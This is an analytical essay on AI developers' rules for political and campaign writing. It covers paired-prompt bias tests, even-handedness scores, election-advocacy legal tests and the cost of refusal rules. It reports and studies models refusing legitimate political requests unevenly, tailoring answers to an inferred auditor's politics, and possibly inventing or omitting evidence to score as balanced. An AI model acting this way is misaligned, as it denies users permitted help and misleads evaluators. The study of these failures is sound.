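OpenAI's limit on campaign messages depends on their content but treats all viewpoints alike. A city that imposed such a limit would probably have to meet the demanding test in *Reed*, but a private company does not.

A rule that names one side is easy to spot in a policy, but it is harder to notice when a rule restricts a subject that mostly interests one side. Suppose a developer forbids all writing about fraud in past elections. The ban covers both people who allege that fraud changed a result and people who deny it, but those who allege it are much more likely to ask for such writing. To measure that burden, the developer would have to count the requests from each side. An unequal count would not prove the rule wrong, since a ban on forged endorsements would also affect one campaign more if that campaign forged more of them.

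### What happened at the IRS

A neutral rule can produce suspicion when officials have a lot of discretion, as happened at the Internal Revenue Service. Its staff had to decide which groups applying for tax-exempt status might be too involved in election campaigns, which took the same kind of open-ended judgement as the agency's revenue rulings on advocacy. In May 2013 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who audits the agency, reported that from 2010 staff had picked out applications by names such as "Tea Party", "Patriots" and "9/12", and by policy positions such as concern about government spending.

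The Inspector General reviewed 296 applications that the staff had set aside. By December 2012, the IRS had approved 108 and rejected none, and applicants had withdrawn 28. The other 160 had been open for between 206 and 1,138 days. The IRS had also sent groups unnecessary questions, including requests for donors' names. The law didn't refer to any political side, but staff applied it using the label "Tea Party", which they said was shorthand for political applications in general. The Inspector General blamed poor management.

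In September 2017 the Inspector General published a second report, on 17 other criteria that the IRS had used between 2004 and 2013. They included "Progressive", "Occupy" and "ACORN", the name of a left-leaning community organisation. The report undermined the common belief that the IRS had singled out only conservatives. It did not establish that the agency had treated both sides equally, because finding flagged groups on both sides doesn't show whether the IRS flagged comparable groups equally often. A month later the IRS apologised to conservative groups in a legal settlement.

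The first audit had followed complaints from members of Congress about the treatment of Tea Party groups, and about two-thirds of the applications it covered had none of the three names. Its findings about the conservative groups were sound, but they did not show whether similar progressive groups fared better. Real applicants don't come in matched pairs, but a developer testing a model can write pairs of requests that differ only in political viewpoint.

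### How a paired-prompt test works

A paired-prompt test sends a model two requests that are identical except for political side and compares the answers. A tester would do it roughly as follows:

1. Choose disputed topics and the kinds of writing to test, such as essays, speeches and fundraising emails.
2. Write two versions of each request, for example an essay arguing that a city should raise police funding and an essay arguing that it should cut it.
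3. Send each version in a separate conversation with the same settings, so that the model cannot balance one answer against the other.
4. Record which requests the model refused, and compare the quality of the answers where it wrote both.
5. Count the pairs in which it treated the two sides differently, and check whether chance could explain the pattern.

Suppose a tester sends 200 pairs and records the refusals:

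| | Right version answered | Right version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Left version answered | 174 | 18 |
| Left version refused | 6 | 2 |

The model refused 8 left versions (4%) and 20 right versions (10%). McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 24 pairs in which the model refused only one side and excludes the 176 in which it treated both sides the same. If the model were equally likely to refuse either side, about 12 of those 24 refusals should fall on each.

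The test statistic is (|18 − 6| − 1)² / 24 = 5.04, where subtracting 1 corrects for the small sample. This gives a p-value of about 0.025, meaning that a model with no tilt would produce a split at least this uneven about 2.5% of the time. Researchers often treat anything below 5% as statistically significant.

The evidence is weaker than it seems. If one of the 18 refusals had been of the left version instead, the split would be 17 to 7, the statistic would drop to 3.38 and the p-value would rise to about 0.07. A tester should report the counts as well as the p-value, and preferably run more pairs.

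McNemar's test also measures only the net tilt toward one side. A model that refused 12 left-wing requests about guns and 12 right-wing requests about immigration would pass easily, although it treated both groups of users unfairly. The test also doesn't measure the quality of the responses in the 174 pairs that the model answered. The model might have written a polished speech for one side and a list of clichés for the other.

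### Anthropic's even-handedness scores

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that deals mainly with that difference in quality. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and requests for analysis. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers on whether both sides got equally helpful answers, whether each answer acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

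For the main score, the grader reads both answers and chooses whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes published with the prompts, counts a pair as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. The grader considers evidence and persuasiveness in arguments, and originality and execution in creative writing.

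In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models gives 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came from humorous stories arguing a political position and requests to convince the user of something, which are close to the writing that campaigns want. Mythos 5.1 also refused less often, 2.1% of the time, down from 5.1%.

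Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran the same public prompts on several companies' models for *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). Their results were less flattering to some developers:

| Published | Tester | Share of pairs rated even-handed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
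| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%, Claude Opus 4.7 95% |
| May 2026 | Phan and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%, Claude Opus 4.7 90%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82%, Grok 4.3 53% |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 98.3%, Claude Mythos 5 94.9% |

Small differences between rows mean little. Testers may have used different system prompts and settings, and in June 2026 Anthropic changed how it handled some answers, which slightly shifted the scores of older models. The nine pairs on each topic also probably succeed or fail together, so the 1,350 pairs provide less information than 1,350 independent pairs would.

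The main score also doesn't show which side a model favoured. A score of 95% means that about 67 of the 1,350 pairs were uneven. A model that favoured the left in all 67 would get the same score as one that favoured each side in about half of them. A model could also score well by refusing both sides, so the separate refusal rate matters. In the 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, Llama 4 refused 9%, and Grok 4 refused almost none.

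### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged in each direction. One charged question on immigration is why America funds "racist border militarization", and another includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

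GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side without being asked to, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Answers to charged liberal questions were less objective than answers to charged conservative ones.

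OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because few conversations are politically slanted, so it is a poor guide to what people get when they ask for political writing. The evaluation doesn't directly compare persuasive essays for opposite sides, because a one-sided answer isn't a fault when the user requested one. OpenAI said in 2026 that it still uses the evaluation, but gave no new scores.

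### What independent tests found

Phan and colleagues also looked for subtler unevenness, such as extra caveats or harsher language for one side. They wrote 50 pairs of topics, including socialism and capitalism, and asked models to argue for and against each topic. GPT-5.5 then compared the answers using a list of 38 techniques for slanting writing. On a scale where 100% would mean no slant in any pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and GPT-5.5 itself scored 38.0%, far below their results on Anthropic's prompts. Part of the gap may come from stricter grading, since a judge that checks for 38 techniques will often find at least one.

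Their second measure, "helpfulness consistency", has a misleading name. It averages how helpful the answers are and doesn't compare the two sides, so a model that refused everyone would be perfectly consistent but score close to zero. The measure is still useful alongside the first, because a model can look balanced by hedging every answer until it helps nobody. The researchers found that Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness made Claude's framing more consistent but reduced its helpfulness by about as much.

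Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Clash of Languages*, asking 11 models for articles, editorials and reports on 14 topics in 16 languages. A grading model judged 14.5% of 12,318 pairs of opposing answers uneven. For gender, immigration and climate change, the rate was between 25% and 40%. In uneven pairs, the answer arguing for the stated position was usually better.

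Refusals followed the same pattern. GPT-5.4-mini refused 11.4% of requests to argue against a position (256 of 2,240) and 4.8% of requests to argue for one (107 of 2,240), which is close to the rates in the worked example. Across all the models, refusals to argue against a position were 2.86 times as common as refusals to argue for one, but three models accounted for most of them, and Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large refused nothing.

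The same researchers measured where each model's supposedly neutral articles fell between its own arguments for and against. The language the prompt was written in explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But most of the variation came from how the request was worded, so a tester who writes only one pair of prompts per topic may mistake an effect of wording for bias.

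Other researchers kept the request the same and changed the user. On contested political topics, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral models refused conservative users more often than liberal ones. Claude answered conservatives more often than liberals, and Grok treated both alike. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of their users. The refusal rates of two Llama models varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's ideology or race, but by only 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education. A test that gave the model no information about the user would miss these differences.

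A model may guess a tester's politics even when the tester doesn't state them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models tended to assume an unidentified questioner wanted an answer a Democrat would give. All six models moved right when told that the questioner was a conservative Republican, and moved left much less when told the questioner was progressive. So when an audit finds a left-wing lean, part of that lean may come from the model's guess about who is running the audit.

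### Pairs that are not mirror images

A difference between two answers shows bias only if the requests deserve the same treatment. Amayuelas and colleagues asked models to argue for and against phrases such as "medical services" and "democratic governance". Few politicians oppose medical services, so a weaker case against medical services may not reflect a political lean. A better pair of requests on health care would ask for a case for public insurance and a case for private insurance, since many people want each.

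Phan and colleagues paired Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, but the two presidents had different records, and an honest critic might have more to say about one of them. The researchers also treated Islam as a left-wing topic and Christianity as a right-wing one. GPT-5.5 wrote a long criticism of Christianity but declined to make what it called a blanket attack on Islam. The political labels are doubtful because Muslims and Christians hold a wide range of political views, but treating the two religions unequally is a problem even without the labels.

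A tester can write nearly identical requests for opposing sides by changing one word, such as the party in a request for a fundraising email. Such pairs are the best evidence of uneven refusal, but they leave out most political argument. Views are even harder to pair in countries with many parties. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* instead compared models' answers with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

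### Claims with unequal evidence

Suppose a tester asks for one essay arguing that childhood vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they don't. An honest model can cite large studies only for the second essay. Anthropic's grader compares the evidence in the two answers, so it might mark the pair as uneven because the model told the truth. The model could get a better score by leaving good evidence out of the second essay or inventing evidence for the first. In the British persuasion experiments, models made more errors when researchers pressed them for facts, which suggests that invention is a real risk.

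A tester could grade effort separately from evidence by checking whether both essays are equally complete and free of lectures to the user. Removing settled factual questions from the test would help, but someone would have to decide which questions are settled. There is strong evidence that tariffs usually do economic harm, and many Republicans cited it before their party changed its position. A model that kept citing the same research would now appear further left by the party's standards, even though its answer had stayed the same.

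### Who grades, and who chooses the issues

A developer can't afford to have people read thousands of essays for every new model, so models do most of the grading. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But graders often agree by chance when most pairs are even-handed. For example, two graders who each marked 90% of pairs as even-handed at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55 for the two models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

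Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains one disagreement between GPT-5 and Claude. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the user asked, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Claude's reading is better for persuasive writing, because a user who wanted a speech isn't helped by hearing that the issue is complicated.

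Amayuelas and colleagues had three models from different developers grade the same pairs, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That range is wider than most gaps between leading models in Anthropic's test. A company's grader might also favour that company's models, though Anthropic's grader ranked a Google model and an xAI model slightly above Claude in 2025. The best check would be to have a panel of people with different politics grade a sample without knowing which model wrote each response.

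The choice of questions can matter even more. In June 2026 the Washington Post tested chatbots for political bias (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Post found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

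*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 and got similar results under the Post's conditions, which limited answers to 30 words. Without the word limit, the share of left-only answers fell to 62%. Without any of the Post's instructions on style, it fell to 34%. It fell to 15.8% when the critic also removed questions on which one party's voters mostly rejected the answer assigned to their side, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

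But the critic also found that 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions showed at least some preference for the left, even though most presented both sides. So the Post's figure exaggerated how one-sided the model was, but the model did lean left. Removing unpopular positions from a test can also hide unequal treatment. A developer that tested only disputes between the two main parties might never notice that its model refused to write for pacifists or libertarians.

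### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

Developers also have a commercial reason to publish bias scores. Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's publication of its test to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking" and a neutral, nonpartisan tool. Its developer may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

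That exception protects persuasive writing, since an official who asks for a one-sided speech has prompted the judgement. The order tells agencies to put the principles into contracts, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay for the removal of its model. The White House budget office then issued guidance for agencies in December 2025.

The order sets no numerical test of neutrality. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma but names no conservative counterpart. The duty of neutrality formally applies to every ideology, but an official looking for violations has a clearer idea of what to look for on the left, much as IRS staff did on the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* warned that pressure to make chatbots more conservative to please officials would undermine trust in them. Its tests of seven chatbots found that, apart from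 Grok, they had changed little in response to politics in Washington.

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* raises the more basic objection that neutrality depends on who is judging and that a moderate position is itself political. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate declaring a model neutral, but it doesn't rule out narrower checks, such as whether a model refuses to write one party's fundraising emails more often than the other's. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that developers urgently need a clear and consistent definition.

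The government has more freedom when choosing software for its own staff than when regulating what companies offer the public. But developers tend to sell much the same model to both, so a change made to keep a federal contract could also alter the speeches and letters that private users get. The order lets developers comply with its rule on partisan judgements less intrusively, by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. An agency could then rerun a developer's paired prompts, as Phan and colleagues did, and see which requests the model handled unevenly.

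## The same requests judged by each rule

Judging the same requests by each rule shows how much the choice of rule affects which users a developer turns away. A paired-prompt test instead keeps the rule the same and changes the political side of the request.

Suppose Senator Rivera, an invented politician, is running for re-election in November, and her state held its primary in August. Ten users ask a model for political writing, nine of them two weeks before the election:

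- a "Vote for Rivera" leaflet, which her campaign will print for 60,000 homes
- a farmers' association's television ad saying that Rivera voted to close rural post offices and asking viewers to "call Rivera and complain", with no further Senate vote scheduled
- the same ad, but nine months before the election
- an op-ed for a carbon tax that doesn't mention Rivera
- 5,000 versions of that op-ed, each adapted by a climate group to a different segment of voters
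- a speech ending "vote for me", which Rivera will deliver to 400 people in a union hall
- one citizen's letter to a newspaper with 20,000 readers, urging them to vote for Rivera
- fifty such letters to small newspapers, signed with invented names
- a balanced comparison of Rivera and her opponent, which a civic group will post to 200,000 homes
- a classroom essay arguing that voters should re-elect Rivera

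Three of the rules need adjustment. The 2002 definition is applied here without its limit to broadcast, cable and satellite, but with its conditions about the candidate, the dates and the audience of 50,000. The functional-equivalent test is applied on its own, although the Supreme Court applied it only to ads that already met the 2002 definition. The multi-factor test combines the IRS rulings with the contextual evidence the government relied on against Wisconsin Right to Life. Under this test, a reviewer weighs whether the message names a candidate, when it appears, who receives it, whether it concerns a pending decision, and what else the sponsor has done.

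In the table, "yes" means the rule covers the request. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's rule covers a request, the user isn't allowed to have the text. If one of the other four covers it, the text only counts as election advocacy, which a law might restrict, tax or require someone to disclose.

| Request | Magic words | 2002 definition | Functional equivalent | Multi-factor | OpenAI 2026 | Anthropic 2026 |
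|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vote for Rivera" leaflet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| "Call Rivera" ad, two weeks before | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Same ad, nine months before | No | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Carbon tax op-ed | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 5,000 versions for voter segments | No | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Speech Rivera will deliver | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
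| One citizen's letter | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fifty letters, invented names | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced comparison | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Classroom essay | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

### Verdicts that need explaining

The leaflet is the most obvious campaign message of the ten, but it is hard to classify under OpenAI's rule. The campaign wants 60,000 copies of one leaflet, and OpenAI doesn't say whether "scaled" refers to the number of different messages or the number of copies. Its examples of forbidden material include emails, texts and posts but not leaflets. The campaign might also argue that a leaflet is the "everyday writing" that OpenAI lets campaigns do.

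The legal tests give different results for the post office ad. The 2002 definition covers it because it names a candidate shortly before an election. The functional-equivalent test does not, because a viewer could reasonably take the ad as a request to press Rivera about post offices. In the Wisconsin case, an expert for the government argued that the group's ads were especially effective electioneering because they were subtle. Chief Justice Roberts replied in the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that, on this argument, the less an ad resembled express advocacy, the more likely it would be to count as express advocacy. He called the approach "heads I win, tails you lose".

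A reviewer weighing several factors would probably treat the October ad as campaigning, since callers can't influence a vote the Senate has already held. The reviewer would probably decide differently if the Senate were about to vote on reopening the post offices, or if the association had run the ad every month for two years.

Moving the ad to February changes the result under the 2002 definition and the multi-factor test, even though the ad's wording stays the same. OpenAI's rule has no dates, so the move doesn't affect the result. That result is unclear in both months, mainly because OpenAI hasn't settled whether a single widely shown ad counts as scaled. OpenAI's separate ban on lobbying, which the table leaves out, might cover the ad in either month.

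A rule with fixed dates can also apply when little is at stake. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the restricted period for Wisconsin Right to Life's ads began thirty days before a primary in which Senator Feingold had no opponent.

The 5,000 versions are by far the largest request, but OpenAI's limit on volume doesn't cover issue advocacy. Bernard presumed that OpenAI adopted the limit because of concerns such as microtargeting, or tailoring messages to small groups, which is what the climate group is doing. Other OpenAI rules might stop part of the work. The Model Spec prohibits versions that exploit a group's characteristics. OpenAI also restricts profiling people or inferring sensitive attributes about them, so the group might not be able to use ChatGPT to sort the voters into segments.

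Anthropic's policy now allows the 5,000 versions if they are accurate and the climate group signs them. Its old ban on targeting, which lasted until November, might not have covered these messages, because they were about a tax and written for groups of people. The multi-factor test gives no clear answer, because the messages name nobody. A reviewer would want to know whether the climate group chose undecided voters in Rivera's state as recipients, and whether Rivera and her opponent disagreed about the tax.

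Rivera's speech contains the same appeal as the leaflet. OpenAI expressly allows it because a person will deliver it, and the 2002 definition doesn't cover it because the hall holds only 400 people. If Rivera read the speech in a television ad, the definition would cover it, and it would be unclear whether OpenAI allows it.

The most serious failure in the table is that all four legal tests classify one citizen's honest letter the same way as fifty letters from people who don't exist. The magic words and functional-equivalent tests apply to one text at a time, and a forged letter can match the honest one word for word. A reviewer using the multi-factor test might discover the forgery, but would already have classed the honest letter as campaigning. Both developers allow the honest letter and forbid the forged ones, and even two letters from invented voters would break their rules.

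The 2002 definition covers the balanced comparison even though it favours nobody, because it names candidates and reaches 200,000 homes in late October. A developer that copied this definition would often make the same mistake. Anthropic found that during the 2026 midterms, people were much more likely to want Claude's help weighing their options in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, than in prominent ones. Elections and voting accounted for about 0.51% of American conversations in the week Anthropic analysed before mid-October, and more than 5% on Election Day. A rule that starts shortly before an election would therefore apply when harmless questions are most common.

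The classroom essay counts as express advocacy under the tests based on wording, because "re-elect Rivera" has only one reasonable meaning. A reviewer allowed to consider the audience would let it through, since only a teacher will read it. Both developers allow it as political writing but might forbid it as schoolwork. OpenAI bans academic dishonesty, and Anthropic bars users from submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". Anthropic's rule could also apply to the citizen's letter if the newspaper requires people to write their own letters.

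The magic words and functional-equivalent tests give the same result for all ten requests. None of the ten is a personal attack like the Yellowtail ad, for which the results would probably differ.

### What each rule depends on

The verdicts differ because each rule depends on different facts. A small change to a request can therefore reverse the answer under one rule without affecting the others:

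| Rule | What decides the answer | A change that turns "yes" into "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Magic words | What the text says | The leaflet reads "Rivera fights for you" |
| 2002 definition | When it appears, whom it names and how many people it can reach | The campaign sends the leaflet 61 days before the election |
| Functional equivalent | How a reasonable person could read it | The leaflet discusses a bill and asks readers to call Rivera about it |
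| Multi-factor | All the circumstances together | The post office ad runs just before a Senate vote |
| OpenAI 2026 | How much material the user makes or sends for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure | A mass email becomes a speech |
| Anthropic 2026 | Whether the user deceives anyone | Fifty real citizens agree to the letters and sign them |

Some of these changes make the message less harmful, and others hardly reduce the harm. If real citizens sign the letters, readers are no longer wrong about who supports Rivera. If the campaign replaces "Vote for Rivera" with "Rivera fights for you", nobody is better informed or less likely to be misled. Deception is the best of the six triggers by this measure, but it is also among the hardest to detect, because a model that reads fifty names usually can't tell whether those people exist.

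The 2002 definition is hard to apply to requests because it depends on the day an ad runs, and a developer knows only the day someone asked for it. A campaign could have a model write its attack ads in August and release them all in the last week of October.

Developers can combine triggers, as OpenAI does by requiring both large volume and a connection to a candidate, party or ballot measure. This spares harmless messages that have only one of these features, such as a single letter backing Rivera, but it also lets through harmful messages that lack either one. Requiring only one feature would cover more harmful messages, but also more harmless ones. The rule would then apply to the letter, the speech and the 5,000 op-eds.

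### The text alone or the stated purpose

A model that judged only the finished text would have to treat the citizen's letter the same as each forged letter, and the classroom essay the same as a campaign leaflet that used the same sentences. A model that also considered the user's instructions could tell these cases apart, but only if the user told the truth.

Roberts had strong reasons for keeping motives out of court. He wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that no reasonable speaker would run an ad if the only defence to a criminal charge were pure motives. In an earlier appeal in the same case, the Federal Election Commission had conceded that a test of the speaker's sincerity would probably be "incapable of workable application". These arguments apply less strongly to a developer, which already has the prompt and isn't prosecuting anyone.

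The larger difficulty for a developer is that users can easily lie about their purpose. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an essay backing Rivera, of whom 900 are students and 100 are campaign workers breaking the developer's rules. If the model helps only people who say the essay is for school, the campaign workers will soon learn to say so, and the model will refuse only the students who didn't think to mention their class.

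A damaging statement is better evidence than an innocent one, because an honest user has little reason to make it. If someone says that the fifty people signing the letters don't exist, the model can usually believe it. A developer can therefore reasonably have the model count a damaging stated purpose against a request, but should be slow to let it write something it would otherwise refuse just because the user gives a good reason.

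Users will learn to leave out damaging statements, so a rule is harder to evade if it depends on details the model needs to do the work. "This is for my class" doesn't change the essay, so anyone can add it or drop it. Someone who wants an op-ed adapted to young renters, however, has to tell the model about them. A forger could ask for fifty unsigned letters and add the names later, but the request would still come from one person asking for fifty letters in different voices.

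Sometimes a rule has to take an innocent purpose into account. Anthropic says its disinformation rule against fake personas does not prohibit "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", and a novelist might want fifty letters to the editor from the residents of an imaginary town. The model could invent the streets and a senator, and have neighbours quarrel with one another's letters. The results would suit a novel but be awkward to send to a newspaper, so the model would not have to work out whether the novelist was lying. OpenAI's practice of drawing scenes of election interference as cartoons has a similar advantage.

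### How many refusals would be mistakes

Models and classifiers apply any rule imperfectly, so a developer must also consider how often each kind of mistake happens. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer receives 1,000,000 political requests and should refuse 20,000 of them. A narrow rule, such as a ban on invented supporters, catches 30% of the 20,000 and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the other 980,000. A broad rule, such as a ban on anything that favours a candidate, catches 85% and wrongly refuses 5%.

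| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 6,000 | 17,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 980 | 49,000 |
| All refusals | 6,980 | 66,000 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 14% | 74% |
| Harmful requests missed | 14,000 | 3,000 |

Under the broad rule, the model wrongly refuses only 5% of legitimate requests, but about three-quarters of its refusals are mistakes. Legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so refusing 5% of them produces more refusals than refusing most of the harmful ones.

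Which rule is better depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Switching from the narrow rule to the broad one stops 11,000 more harmful requests and wrongly refuses 48,020 more legitimate ones, or about 4.4 wrong refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. The broad rule is therefore better if answering one harmful request does more than 4.4 times as much damage as refusing one legitimate request. A forged notice telling voters that their polling place has moved would easily do that much damage, but one more exaggerated leaflet about Rivera probably would not.

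The calculation also depends on what people do after a refusal. If half the people behind the harmful requests get the text from another model, the broad rule prevents only 5,500 more harmful texts, with about 8.7 wrong refusals for each one. Honest users can switch models too, so refusing them does less harm. But a student with an essay due may give up, while a firm with a paying client will probably keep looking.

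The assumed share of harmful requests, 2%, is probably far too high for an ordinary chatbot. In the week that Anthropic studied, requests that violated its election rules appeared in roughly one in 2,900 political conversations, or about 350 in a million, assuming they all came up in such conversations. With the same error rates, the narrow rule would produce about 105 correct refusals and 1,000 wrong ones per million conversations. The broad rule would produce about 300 correct refusals and 50,000 wrong ones, so more than 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. It would be worth adopting over the narrow rule only if a harmful answer did about 250 times as much damage as a wrong refusal.

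The measured rate is uncertain because it is based on a few conversations and includes only violations that Anthropic's analysis recognised. It also comes from a consumer app. A developer whose model runs inside campaign software might see a much higher rate, so the same rule may not suit both products.

Small tests don't show a model's true error rate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 300 legitimate prompts in the test Anthropic published in April 2026. When a test finds no errors, statisticians often estimate the highest plausible error rate as three divided by the number of trials, which here is 1%. At that rate, a developer would wrongly refuse 9,800 of the 980,000 legitimate requests, ten times as many as under the narrow rule. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 legitimate prompts with no wrong refusals, and the prompts would have to resemble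 real requests.

### Responses short of refusal

A developer has options besides answering or refusing. If the broad rule flags everything the narrow rule catches, the developer could refuse the 6,980 requests caught by the narrow rule and respond more mildly to the 59,020 that only the broad rule flags. About 81% of those 59,020 would be legitimate, so the milder response should inconvenience honest users very little.

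**Disclosure** suits senders who are willing to identify themselves. Rivera's campaign could print its name on the leaflet, and a campaign chatbot could say that it is an AI system, as Anthropic requires at the start of a chat or in the product's interface. The notice doesn't have to name the model. Disclosure works badly for the forged letters because their author wants to hide. A developer could try to mark the text. OpenAI puts an invisible watermark in images made with its tools and is previewing a website where people can check for it. Bernard reports that Google apparently marks text as well. But a watermark would show only that an AI system wrote a letter, so the honest citizen's letter would carry the same mark as the forged ones.

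A **volume limit** would deal with the 5,000 op-eds better than any of the six rules. If each account could produce fifty versions a day, the climate group would need 100 days, but the election is two weeks away. Nobody would have to decide whether a message about a carbon tax is campaigning. An honest group translating a voting guide into sixty languages would get the last ten on the second day. The forger could still get all fifty letters on the first day, so the limit can't replace a rule against deception.

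**Account review** makes better use of a narrow rule that misses most harmful requests. Suppose, again for illustration, that a filter flags 30% of harmful requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones, and that the flags are independent. Someone who sends ten harmful requests has a 97% chance of being flagged at least once, compared with 1% for someone who sends ten legitimate ones. If staff review an account only after two flags, the chance of a review is 85% for the first person and about one in 22,000 for the second.

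Real flags are not independent. A comedian who writes political parodies might set off the filter every day, so someone should read the conversations before closing the account. A warning, which Anthropic now lists among its possible responses, would give the comedian a chance to explain. Reviewing accounts takes time, and the model may already have written the text. The delay matters little for an operation that lasts months, like those Anthropic investigated in 2026, but a false polling notice can do its damage in a day, so refusing at once to write one is still better.

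Developers could also verify some users in advance. Anthropic lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards through programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI offers voting-system manufacturers registered with the US Election Assistance Commission special access to its security models. A similar programme could let Rivera's committee, which has to register with the Federal Election Commission, produce more campaign material if it used its real name. Only requests for large volumes should require verification, because a retired teacher writing one letter has no committee to register. The programme would also need to approve newcomers quickly, or Rivera would have access months before a challenger who entered the race late.
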